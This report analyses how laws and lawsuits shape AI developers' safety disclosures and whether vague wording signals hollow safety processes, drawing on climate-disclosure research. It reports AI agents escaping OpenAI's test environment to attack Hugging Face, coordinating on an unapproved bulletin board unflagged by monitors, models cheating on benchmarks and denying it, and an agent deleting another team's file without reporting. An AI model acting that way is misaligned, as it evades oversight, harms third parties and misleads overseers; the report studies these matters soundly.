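SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim about how well a chatbot answers health questions would normally fall outside SB 53, though other laws might cover it.

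In one hypothetical, Anthropic states in August that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private figures show a nearly twofold speedup. The statement could be true but misleading, which would be enough to violate SB 53 if the difference were material. Anthropic could answer that it made a reasonable judgment in good faith. There would be much less to dispute if Anthropic had written only that AI was "helping somewhat."

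SB 53 also penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. This gives companies an incentive to avoid precise promises in their frameworks, since they can be fined for breaking each one. A company can reduce this exposure by moving a promise to a voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply.

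New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general would be able to sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit required reports. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators originally passed covered only statements that a developer knew were false or materially misleading. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

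*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new act as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could give outsiders evidence missing from published documents. But where auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will struggle to show that it broke a vague promise.

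### The statements now in dispute

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes statements that range from very vague, such as that safety is "core to our mission," to fairly precise, such as that ChatGPT agent beats human performance "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks.

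Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable includes an international study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. The study is a fair response to an advertisement that presents ChatGPT as generally trustworthy, but it has little bearing on the data science claim, which could be true even of a model that summarizes the news badly.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. The title of the announcement from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, also emphasizes deception about safety. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches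 people to hurt themselves or others, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

The states coordinated, used the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight suits therefore aren't independent assessments of OpenAI.

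"ChatGPT is safe" is a vague claim, but its vagueness may not protect OpenAI from liability. Consumer protection law looks at the overall impression that a company's marketing gives ordinary people, and a parent could easily read "safe" as a factual claim about what the product will do to a child. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a recent precedent in which a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for kids when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, so OpenAI's lawyers probably worry more about consumer protection suits.

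California's suit is closer to the subject of system cards, since it concerns how OpenAI tests experimental models. The California Attorney General's Office announced it in November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In July, AI agents that were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

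In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The caption doesn't cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, but a court could decide the case without interpreting SB 53's bans.

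A group of state attorneys general had already disputed one of these assurances in August. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment was really secure and isolated.

| Statement in dispute | Who disputes it | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Almost nothing, since a company can have several core aims |
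| ChatGPT agent beats humans by a significant margin on data science tasks | Florida | A repeat of the test with a different result |
| ChatGPT is safe | Eight states | Serious harm to users, if "safe" means that such harm is rare |
| OpenAI monitors its experimental models robustly | California | A long attack that the monitors missed, although "robust" leaves room for argument |
| The test environment was isolated | Several attorneys general | One escape |

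The isolation claim is the easiest of these to refute, even though it contains no number. The allegations in these suits are still unproven, and the courts will also have to decide whether OpenAI's statements mattered to the people who heard them.

### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC has described the subject as risks to consumers and hasn't said whether it is considering a deception case, an unfairness case or both. The FTC hasn't identified any statement as misleading. Some coverage treats the investigation as an inquiry into the companies' safety statements, but the FTC hasn't confirmed that.

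The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. A developer that announced strong safeguards before testing them could therefore fall short of this standard even if the tests later went well.

Because an unfairness case doesn't depend on wording, a company could lose one without having published anything false. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh.

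Brinsa argues that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" can be harmless description or a testable product claim, depending on where they appear. The legal risk seems greatest in sales material, where a business customer might rely on such words when deciding whether to buy. System cards are harder to judge because few consumers read them, though journalists and business customers do.

Brinsa reports that the FTC also plans to ask METR, an outside evaluator, for information. If a company expects regulators to request an evaluator's files, its lawyers may want to give the evaluator fewer documents. But a company that can show it invited and responded to criticism will find it easier to argue that it acted in good faith.

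### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Liability should make developers more careful with precise claims. A developer that writes "our monitor catches 99% of attacks" has a strong reason to check the figure, and a developer that invented it could face a lawsuit. Readers can therefore trust a precise claim somewhat more than they could if lying carried no legal risk.

Liability gives lawyers a reason to remove even details that are probably true. Suppose a system card contains 74 precise claims, each with a 99% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%. SB 53's good-faith exception would cover most honest mistakes, but the company might still have to pay lawyers to prove that a mistake was honest. Replacing half of the precise claims with vague ones would reduce the risk, with no obvious downside for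 the company.

Companies can also suffer for being candid about danger. When the attorneys general announced their October suits, Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The California Attorney General's Office cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the risks. It also uses OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Prosecutors can reasonably bring these statements up, but a lawyer at another AI company could conclude that it is safer to write less about what might go wrong.

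Saying nothing is often legally safer than giving a partial explanation. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud over half-truths, but not over pure omissions, where the missing information doesn't make anything the company said misleading. A company that publishes three of its five test results could therefore be in a worse position than one that publishes none, at least where no other law requires disclosure.

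Studies of ordinary companies have found that legal risk can either reduce or increase what they disclose. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 lawsuits over what companies had told investors and found that the companies disclosed less after being sued. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared companies affected by changes in the law with others and found that those facing a higher risk of lawsuits issued more earnings forecasts, mainly when the news was bad. Both findings can be right, because the threat of a suit may push companies to admit bad news early, while being sued may teach them to avoid statements that someone could use against them later.

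Neither study is about AI safety. Investors find out within months whether an earnings forecast was right, but a claim that safeguards are sufficient might never get a clear test. Liability probably discourages false claims less when nobody can show they are false, so AI developers could face relatively stronger pressure to be vague.

Developers still publish numbers despite the legal pressure. OpenAI released the detailed Astra card three months after Florida sued the company. Lawyers also don't always make the public version of a document vaguer, since Anthropic's claim about its research speed was more definite in public than in private.

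### Allowing for lawyers when grading

A grader shouldn't raise a vague claim's score just because a lawyer may have edited it, since the reader is missing the same information either way. But the possibility of legal editing makes a low specificity score harder to interpret, because it could mean that a company did little safety work or that it did a lot and described it cautiously.

Legal caution should most affect promises and conclusions such as "sufficient," because later events can make these look false. It should have less effect on results that a company has already measured and checked. OpenAI's refusal to put a number on how much monitoring it is willing to lose fits this pattern, because critics could point to a definite breach if OpenAI exceeded that number. But the number would also be missing if OpenAI didn't know what it should be or had never tried to work it out.

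Graders can look for evidence that distinguishes these explanations. If a company's technical paper gives a figure and the launch post says only "significantly," the company measured the effect and the vagueness came from editing. If a figure is missing from the next version of a document soon after a lawsuit on the same subject, legal caution is a more likely explanation, although the timing could be a coincidence. An outside evaluator who has seen the internal version can settle the question for a particular claim.

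Legal risk is a poor reason to leave out a sample size. Once OpenAI had published its 0% result for Astra on difficult or impossible tasks, adding the true number of cases would have created very little extra liability. Including it might have reduced the liability by making clear how strong a conclusion the result could support.

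## What corporate climate reporting shows about vague wording and conduct

Climate reporting lets researchers test whether companies that write vaguely also do less. Thousands of companies publish climate promises, and their yearly greenhouse gas emissions show roughly whether they polluted more or less afterward. Researchers can't run the same test on AI developers, because only about a dozen have published safety frameworks and there is no agreed way to measure the quality of their safety work.

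### The cheap talk index

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured how much of what companies promise about the climate is cheap talk, meaning commitments that cost nothing to make because they bind the company to nothing definite. They used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. The model finds the passages that describe a climate commitment or action and sorts them into specific and non-specific. In a blog post about the study, Bingler and colleagues describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable." The index is

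cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

Here is how it would work for an invented report with six passages about the climate:

| Passage | Commitment or action? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|
| We will cut our factories' emissions by 30% from 2019 levels by 2030. | Yes | Yes |
| We replaced 140 diesel trucks with electric ones this year. | Yes | Yes |
| We are committed to a greener future. | Yes | No |
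| We will work with our suppliers to reduce our footprint. | Yes | No |
| We will keep sustainability at the heart of what we do. | Yes | No |
| Flooding could disrupt our largest plant. | No | Not counted |

Three of the five commitments are vague, so the index is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The company could lower it to 0.5, with little benefit to the climate, by deleting the vague line about a greener future or by adding a specific promise to turn off the lobby lights at 9 p.m.

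The index also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises. The European Corporate Governance Institute's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* reports that about 72% of firms are behind the emissions path they pledged over the past decade. On average, their yearly rate of reduction is 5.8 percentage points below what the pledge requires. Most firms fell behind even though their pledges were precise enough for someone to calculate the shortfall.

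### Vague commitments and emissions

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. They chose annual reports partly because these are legally binding, so companies have more reason to be accurate in them than in sustainability brochures. Commitments became nearly 20% more common over the period, while cheap talk rose by almost 80%.

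Bingler and colleagues' main results are that companies with more cheap talk increase their emissions faster and get more negative environmental news coverage. The detailed results in their slides on the study are more mixed.

| What they compared with cheap talk | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | No clear link (p = 0.38) | A link in one of two estimates (p = 0.01 and 0.28) |
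| Growth in total emissions, including suppliers and customers | No clear link (p = 0.86) | Faster growth (p < 0.001) |
| Negative environmental news the following year | Weak link (p = 0.08) | More negative news (p = 0.01) |

The link with emissions therefore appears only in the last four years of the sample. It is also strongest for total emissions, which depend partly on what other companies do and are often estimated. For 2017 to 2020, the coefficient for total emissions is about 0.32. If the researchers measured growth as a fraction, the emissions of a company whose index was 0.1 higher grew about 3 percentage points faster.

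That is a large difference, but the equation adjusts only for the company's country and for its sector in each year, not for its size or sales growth. A fast-growing company might emit more and also have had no time to work out detailed climate plans, in which case its vague wording would be a side effect of its growth.

The link is also far too weak to judge a single company by. The whole equation, including the country and sector adjustments, explains about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth. Even if cheap talk accounted for all of that 7%, its correlation with emissions growth would be only about 0.27. At that correlation, if both measures followed a bell curve, a company with above-average cheap talk would have above-average emissions growth about 59% of the time.

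The influence between cheap talk and news coverage could run in either direction. Companies with more cheap talk had more negative news the following year, but companies in the news for environmental incidents tended to have more cheap talk in the same year's report. A company might respond to bad coverage with vague promises, and those promises might attract further criticism.

### Voluntary schemes and investor pressure

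Bingler and colleagues also compared companies that took part in three climate initiatives with companies that did not. The first initiative, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), published voluntary recommendations on what companies should report. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD had a cheap talk index about 4 points higher than other companies, after controlling for financial variables. The gap was smaller and less certain between 2017 and 2020.

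Climate Action 100+ is an investor group that presses selected companies directly. With the same controls, those companies had an index about 3.6 points lower, which is one fewer vague commitment in a report with 28 commitments. Companies that had announced targets under the Science Based Targets initiative, which has a third party check them, showed no clear difference from the rest.

The published article reports these findings as associations. Investors chose which companies to press, and companies chose whether to support the TCFD, so both groups may have differed from other companies to begin with. The pattern still makes sense, because a company can support a reporting scheme without answering anyone's questions, while an investor who asks for a figure will notice if the company doesn't give one.

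### Companies that talk more

A second line of research seems to point the other way. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, last revised March 2026) covers 4,921 companies worldwide from 2002 to 2024. It examines their earnings calls, in which executives present results and then take analysts' questions. According to Board Agenda, the researchers searched the call transcripts for combinations of keywords in an early version of the paper.

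Some companies have obvious reasons to discuss the climate, so the researchers separated the talk that a company's characteristics would predict from the rest. For example, if a steel maker's executives mentioned the climate 15 times in a call, and 10 mentions would be typical for a company like theirs, the paper would call the other five discretionary talk. Companies with more discretionary talk later cut their emissions more. In industries where cuts are difficult, such as energy, the reductions appeared only over longer periods.

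Both results can be true because Bingler and colleagues measured how vague a company's commitments are, while Dzieliński and colleagues measured how much its managers talk. If one company makes 10 commitments, 8 of them vague, and another makes 40, 10 of them vague, the first has a cheap talk index of 0.8 and the second has one of 0.25, even though the second talks more and makes more vague commitments. If the second company cut its emissions and the first didn't, that would be consistent with both studies.

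Dzieliński and colleagues also found that unscripted answers predicted emission cuts better than prepared remarks did. In a 2024 version of the paper, they reported that since the Paris Agreement only the answers had been predictive, perhaps because climate talk had become a standard part of prepared remarks. A system card is more like prepared remarks than unscripted answers. A developer's staff may give more informative answers to an outside evaluator who can ask follow-up questions, but few readers see those answers.

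The evidence that companies' climate talk predicts emissions cuts is disputed. The 2024 version found no such link in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. *Are corporate climate efforts genuine?* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2022) analyzed 725 sustainability reports and found mixed results that depended on the type of talk.

In *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) followed 2,707 public companies from 2010 to 2021. They compared each company with itself over time and found no clear relationship between climate language in its prepared remarks and its emissions over the next one, two or three years. Climate language in managers' answers also did not predict the next year's change in emissions. However, more climate language in the prepared remarks was associated with more news reports of greenwashing a year later. A researcher who measured conduct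 by bad press would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one who measured it by emissions.

### Specific warnings to investors

Since December 2005, companies listed in the United States have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Regulators and investors often complain that these descriptions are boilerplate that could apply to any company. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether more specific descriptions are more useful.

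Their measure counts the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the total by the number of words. "A supplier could let us down" scores zero. "A fire at TSMC in Taiwan could delay 40% of our orders" has three such items in twelve words, so it scores 0.25. The average section scored 0.054. When accounting students rated 94 of the sections, their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the computer's scores, so the measure captures some of what people mean by "specific" but misses much of it.

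Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved more, up or down, when the risk section was more specific. Hope and colleagues take this as a sign that investors learned something. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4% over the three days measured. To check whether the specificity scores were only reflecting some lasting feature of the companies, the researchers matched the 2006 scores with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the sections were mandatory. The effect disappeared, as expected if the scores were not reflecting such a feature.

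The paper also looked at valuations by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic figure for each company. If an analyst understands a company's risks, a wide gap between the two figures should come before a big surprise in the share price. This was true for the fifth of companies with the most specific reporting, but not reliably for the fifth with the least specific.

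Specific wording seems to help readers, but the study doesn't show that companies that use it behave better. If anything, companies with more volatile share prices wrote more specific risk sections, so a reader who treated vagueness as a warning sign would have been more suspicious of companies with steadier ones.

Companies that spent more on research and development were less specific in their climate reporting, presumably because details could help their competitors. The effects on share prices and trading were detectable only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers, by contrast, spend heavily on research, so their documents would probably be somewhat vague even if their safety work were excellent.

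Specific wording can also sway readers in ways that have little to do with the size of the risk. In experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, people were more willing to invest when given more detail about a risk's causes and less willing when given more detail about its consequences. A system card that explains at length how a model might misbehave could therefore reassure readers more than one that describes the damage, even if the danger is the same.

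### Applying this to AI developers

Researchers could easily calculate a cheap talk index for AI safety frameworks but would struggle to learn whether it predicts anything. With twelve developers, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.27, the generous estimate from the climate data, researchers would need about 105 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using several documents from each company wouldn't help much, because documents from the same company tend to resemble each other.

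The index would be even less informative if companies copied each other's wording. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) ran the ClimateBERT classifiers on reports from 828 American companies in *Discourse vs emissions* and found that styles were so similar across sectors and sizes that imitation seemed likely. Larger companies and heavier polluters were slightly more likely to describe specific actions, though the researchers had predicted the opposite for polluters. If a new AI developer modeled its framework on Anthropic's, the wording would mostly be evidence about Anthropic rather than the new developer.

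The bigger obstacle is that AI safety has no outcome measure like emissions. Emissions are an imperfect measure, because a company can lower them by selling a factory and raise them by winning customers. In the data that Chortareas and colleagues used, total emissions were unchanged from the year before in 3,929 of 16,258 cases, which suggests that some of the figures were estimates or had been carried forward. But a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and researchers can often get the figures from a data provider.

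Safety incidents are the most obvious substitute, but a developer has to notice an incident before it can report one, so a company with good monitoring may look worse than a company with none. OpenAI failed to notice the July attack by its own agents, and if Hugging Face had missed it too, OpenAI's record would have looked better. Researchers could also count how often testing delayed or changed a release, but developers decide which of those cases to publish.

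Even a strong correlation across developers wouldn't show that better wording improves conduct. Chortareas and colleagues found a similar pattern in corporate climate reporting that came mostly from lasting differences between companies. They divided each company's emissions growth by its earlier climate talk and compared the result with how much of its debt came from banks. Companies with higher ratios had a smaller share of bank debt than others in their industry. When the researchers used the same observations to compare each company with itself over time, the relationship shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

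The emissions result from Bingler and colleagues could have the same weakness, because their equation does not adjust for lasting differences between companies. Careful companies might both write precisely and cut emissions, without the writing causing the cuts. If so, a regulator that forced a careless AI developer to add numbers to its system card would make the card more precise without making the developer more careful. The numbers would still give outsiders something to check.

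## Whether vague wording marks hollow process at AI developers

A reader who treats vague wording as a sign of a hollow process can misjudge a company that describes a sound process vaguely or a hollow one precisely. In climate reports, vague wording was at most weakly linked to conduct, and nobody seems to have tested the link across AI developers. In a few cases, though, insiders, outside reviewers or later disclosures have revealed the process behind a developer's wording.

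### Four cases from one company

A process counts as sound in this table if an outside reviewer found a problem and the company acted on it. This is a low standard, since a company could meet it by fixing one problem and ignoring ten others.

| | Sound process | Hollow or failing process |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Bioweapons safeguards for GPT-5: OpenAI published the testers' hours and the jailbreaks they found, and was patching another that the UK AI Security Institute had found | The 2023 pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power to one safety effort, which insiders say it never met |
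| Vague wording | The "rigorous testing" and "remediation" behind Astra: SecureBio later described a fix to a successor model | Assurances about robust monitoring of experimental models: OpenAI's monitors failed to flag agents that later attacked another company |

All four cases come from OpenAI, so a single company can produce every combination of wording and process. A grader who finds one vague sentence in an OpenAI document therefore can't assume much about the work behind the next vague sentence.

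OpenAI's 20% compute pledge is the best-documented case of a hollow process behind specific wording. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips.

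*The New Yorker* later put the actual figure at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. According to excerpts that the blogger thezvi published in *OpenAI #16*, the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, complained to the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

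The pledge was also less precise than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference in compute. OpenAI could have delivered most of the compute in the fourth year, in which case nobody could have shown a breach in 2024. OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute," and in 2024 it maintained that it was keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company.

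The two percentages also have different bases. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the 1–2% was a share of its total compute. If the total had doubled in the meantime, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount, close to the 5% reading. The reported remark that the commitment was never realistic is therefore stronger evidence that the pledge was hollow than the gap between 20% and 2% is.

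### Precise numbers that didn't make the table

xAI reported in 2025 that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman calls xAI's claims dubious in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, because the model didn't refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve gas. The post allows that xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose, so this example casts doubt on the number without showing that the testing was hollow.

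The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding." A test that can't affect a release fits the definition of a hollow process. But the reviewers worked mostly from public documents, and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it could have an internal procedure that they never saw.

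Even a company that takes testing seriously can publish a precise but unreliable number. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not check how many of the passes involved cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on such challenges. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding published solutions online, leaving an honest pass rate of 26.1%. Cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is, so a company that trusted the inflated scores would at least err toward caution.

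### What lay behind the vague statements

SecureBio's account of the fix to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that real work lay behind OpenAI's sentence about "rigorous testing," although that sentence was about the earlier model. In a partly similar case, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted its conclusion despite finding the published argument inadequate.

There seems to be no public case of an outside reviewer confirming a vaguely described security measure, although security is where companies have the best excuse for vagueness. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had reached the second of five security levels, but gave no evidence. Stein-Perlman, an informed reader, calls the claim "totally credible" but hadn't inspected anything. Stein-Perlman notes in the same post that Google DeepMind used classifiers, programs that screen a model's answers, and didn't mention this in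 its report. The safeguard was therefore real, but readers couldn't tell whether it worked.

The failure of OpenAI's monitoring is easier to document. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's agents passed notes to each other for months before they attacked Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI's own report showed its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Missing months of messages is much harder to excuse than missing a single event. OpenAI's monitors may still have caught other problems, which is why the table says "hollow or failing."

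Hurried testing is a weaker example. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch. About a week after the launch, two of OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company needed "rigorous testing" and "careful consideration at every step." This wording is vague, but they were describing what OpenAI needed to do, not how it had tested GPT-4o. A nine-day limit also doesn't prove that the tests were useless. Four days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio delivered the findings that changed the model.

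These cases can't show how often each combination occurs. Employees rarely contact journalists when testing goes well, so hollow processes are more likely to become news. But Kahn reports that OpenAI used to make departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company. These agreements presumably kept some failures out of the news. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

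### From vague wording to a probability

Suppose that 40 of 100 safety processes are hollow, and that companies vaguely describe 80% of the hollow ones and 50% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Hollow | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| Precise wording | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 62 vaguely described processes, 32 (52%) are hollow, compared with 8 of the 38 precisely described ones (21%). The overall rate is 40%. A critic who called every vaguely described process hollow would be wrong about 30 of them.

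In this example, vague wording multiplies the odds that a process is hollow by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, while precise wording multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. Precise wording is therefore stronger evidence against hollowness than vague wording is for it. The next table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

| Scenario | Hollow overall | Hollow ones described vaguely | Sound ones described vaguely | Chance of hollow if vague | Chance of hollow if precise |
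|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 80% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Companies with sound processes usually write precisely | 40% | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Lawyers make almost everyone vague | 40% | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Hollow processes are rare | 10% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| Hollow processes are common | 70% | 80% | 50% | 79% | 48% |
| Companies with hollow processes learn to write precisely | 40% | 30% | 50% | 29% | 48% |

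If lawyers make almost every developer write vaguely, vague wording is weak evidence of a hollow process, raising the probability by only three percentage points. In the last row, the effect reverses, and precise documents are more likely than vague ones to reflect a hollow process.

The starting case probably overstates slightly how much a reader can learn from wording. It implies a correlation of about 0.30 between vague wording and hollow process, while the highest estimate from the climate data was 0.27.

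A reader could also err by counting every vague sentence as new evidence. If the same lawyer edited ten vague claims in one card, the reader learns little more from all ten than from the first. Counting them separately would multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times, raising the chance of a hollow process from 40% to about 99%.

### Do companies with better grades have better-behaved models?

Another approach is to compare companies' grades with how their models behave when outsiders test them. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index scores each company overall on a scale where an A is 4.0. In December, the security startup Gray Swan published test results for many of the same companies' newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

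One of Gray Swan's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

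Five companies have both an index score and a known place in the cheating results:

| Company | Index score | Model tested | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | An open-weight model | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The range for Z.ai covers the four open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Z.ai's model among the worst performers, though ahead of Grok 4.7.

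The two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 5 are at least this close to the index's order (the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbors), so a match this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Counting equally close matches to the reverse order doubles this, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.083, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

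The result also depends heavily on which model represents each company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate in the test. If it replaced Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's representative, the rankings would be three swaps apart and the p-value would rise to 0.48. The rates are uncertain too. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

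Using a different test can also change the order. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could hijack a model with prompt injections. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), two Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, followed by the Claude models. This puts Google, which has the third-highest index score, first.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute had found less cheating by Anthropic's models than by OpenAI's in its own hacking tests. All five models cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The institute tested older models on a different kind of task, so these results don't contradict Gray Swan's. But comparing the index with behavior would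 have shown the top two companies in the expected order in July and not in December.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so its independence matters. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Even a perfect match between the rankings wouldn't answer the main question, because the index measures behavior as well as wording. Its 37 indicators include several safety benchmarks and companies' records on real harm. The index's separate grade for information sharing is closer to a disclosure score, but it has too many ties to rank five companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B−, and Z.ai and xAI both got a D.

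Model behavior is also an imperfect measure of a developer's safety process. A developer could train a model that rarely cheats and still ignore its own risk assessments. A careful developer could find that its model cheats often, publish the rate and restrict the model. Wealth could explain much of the pattern too, since a rich company can afford both better training and longer safety documents.

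The index's reviewers concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." They criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though the two companies have the second- and third-highest scores in the index.

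### The case for treating vagueness as a warning

Some details are easy for a company to publish if it did the work. Sample size is the clearest example, because anyone who ran a test knows how many cases it had. A company that didn't run the test properly would have to make the number up. Omitting such details is therefore much more suspicious than omitting a description of an unpatched flaw.

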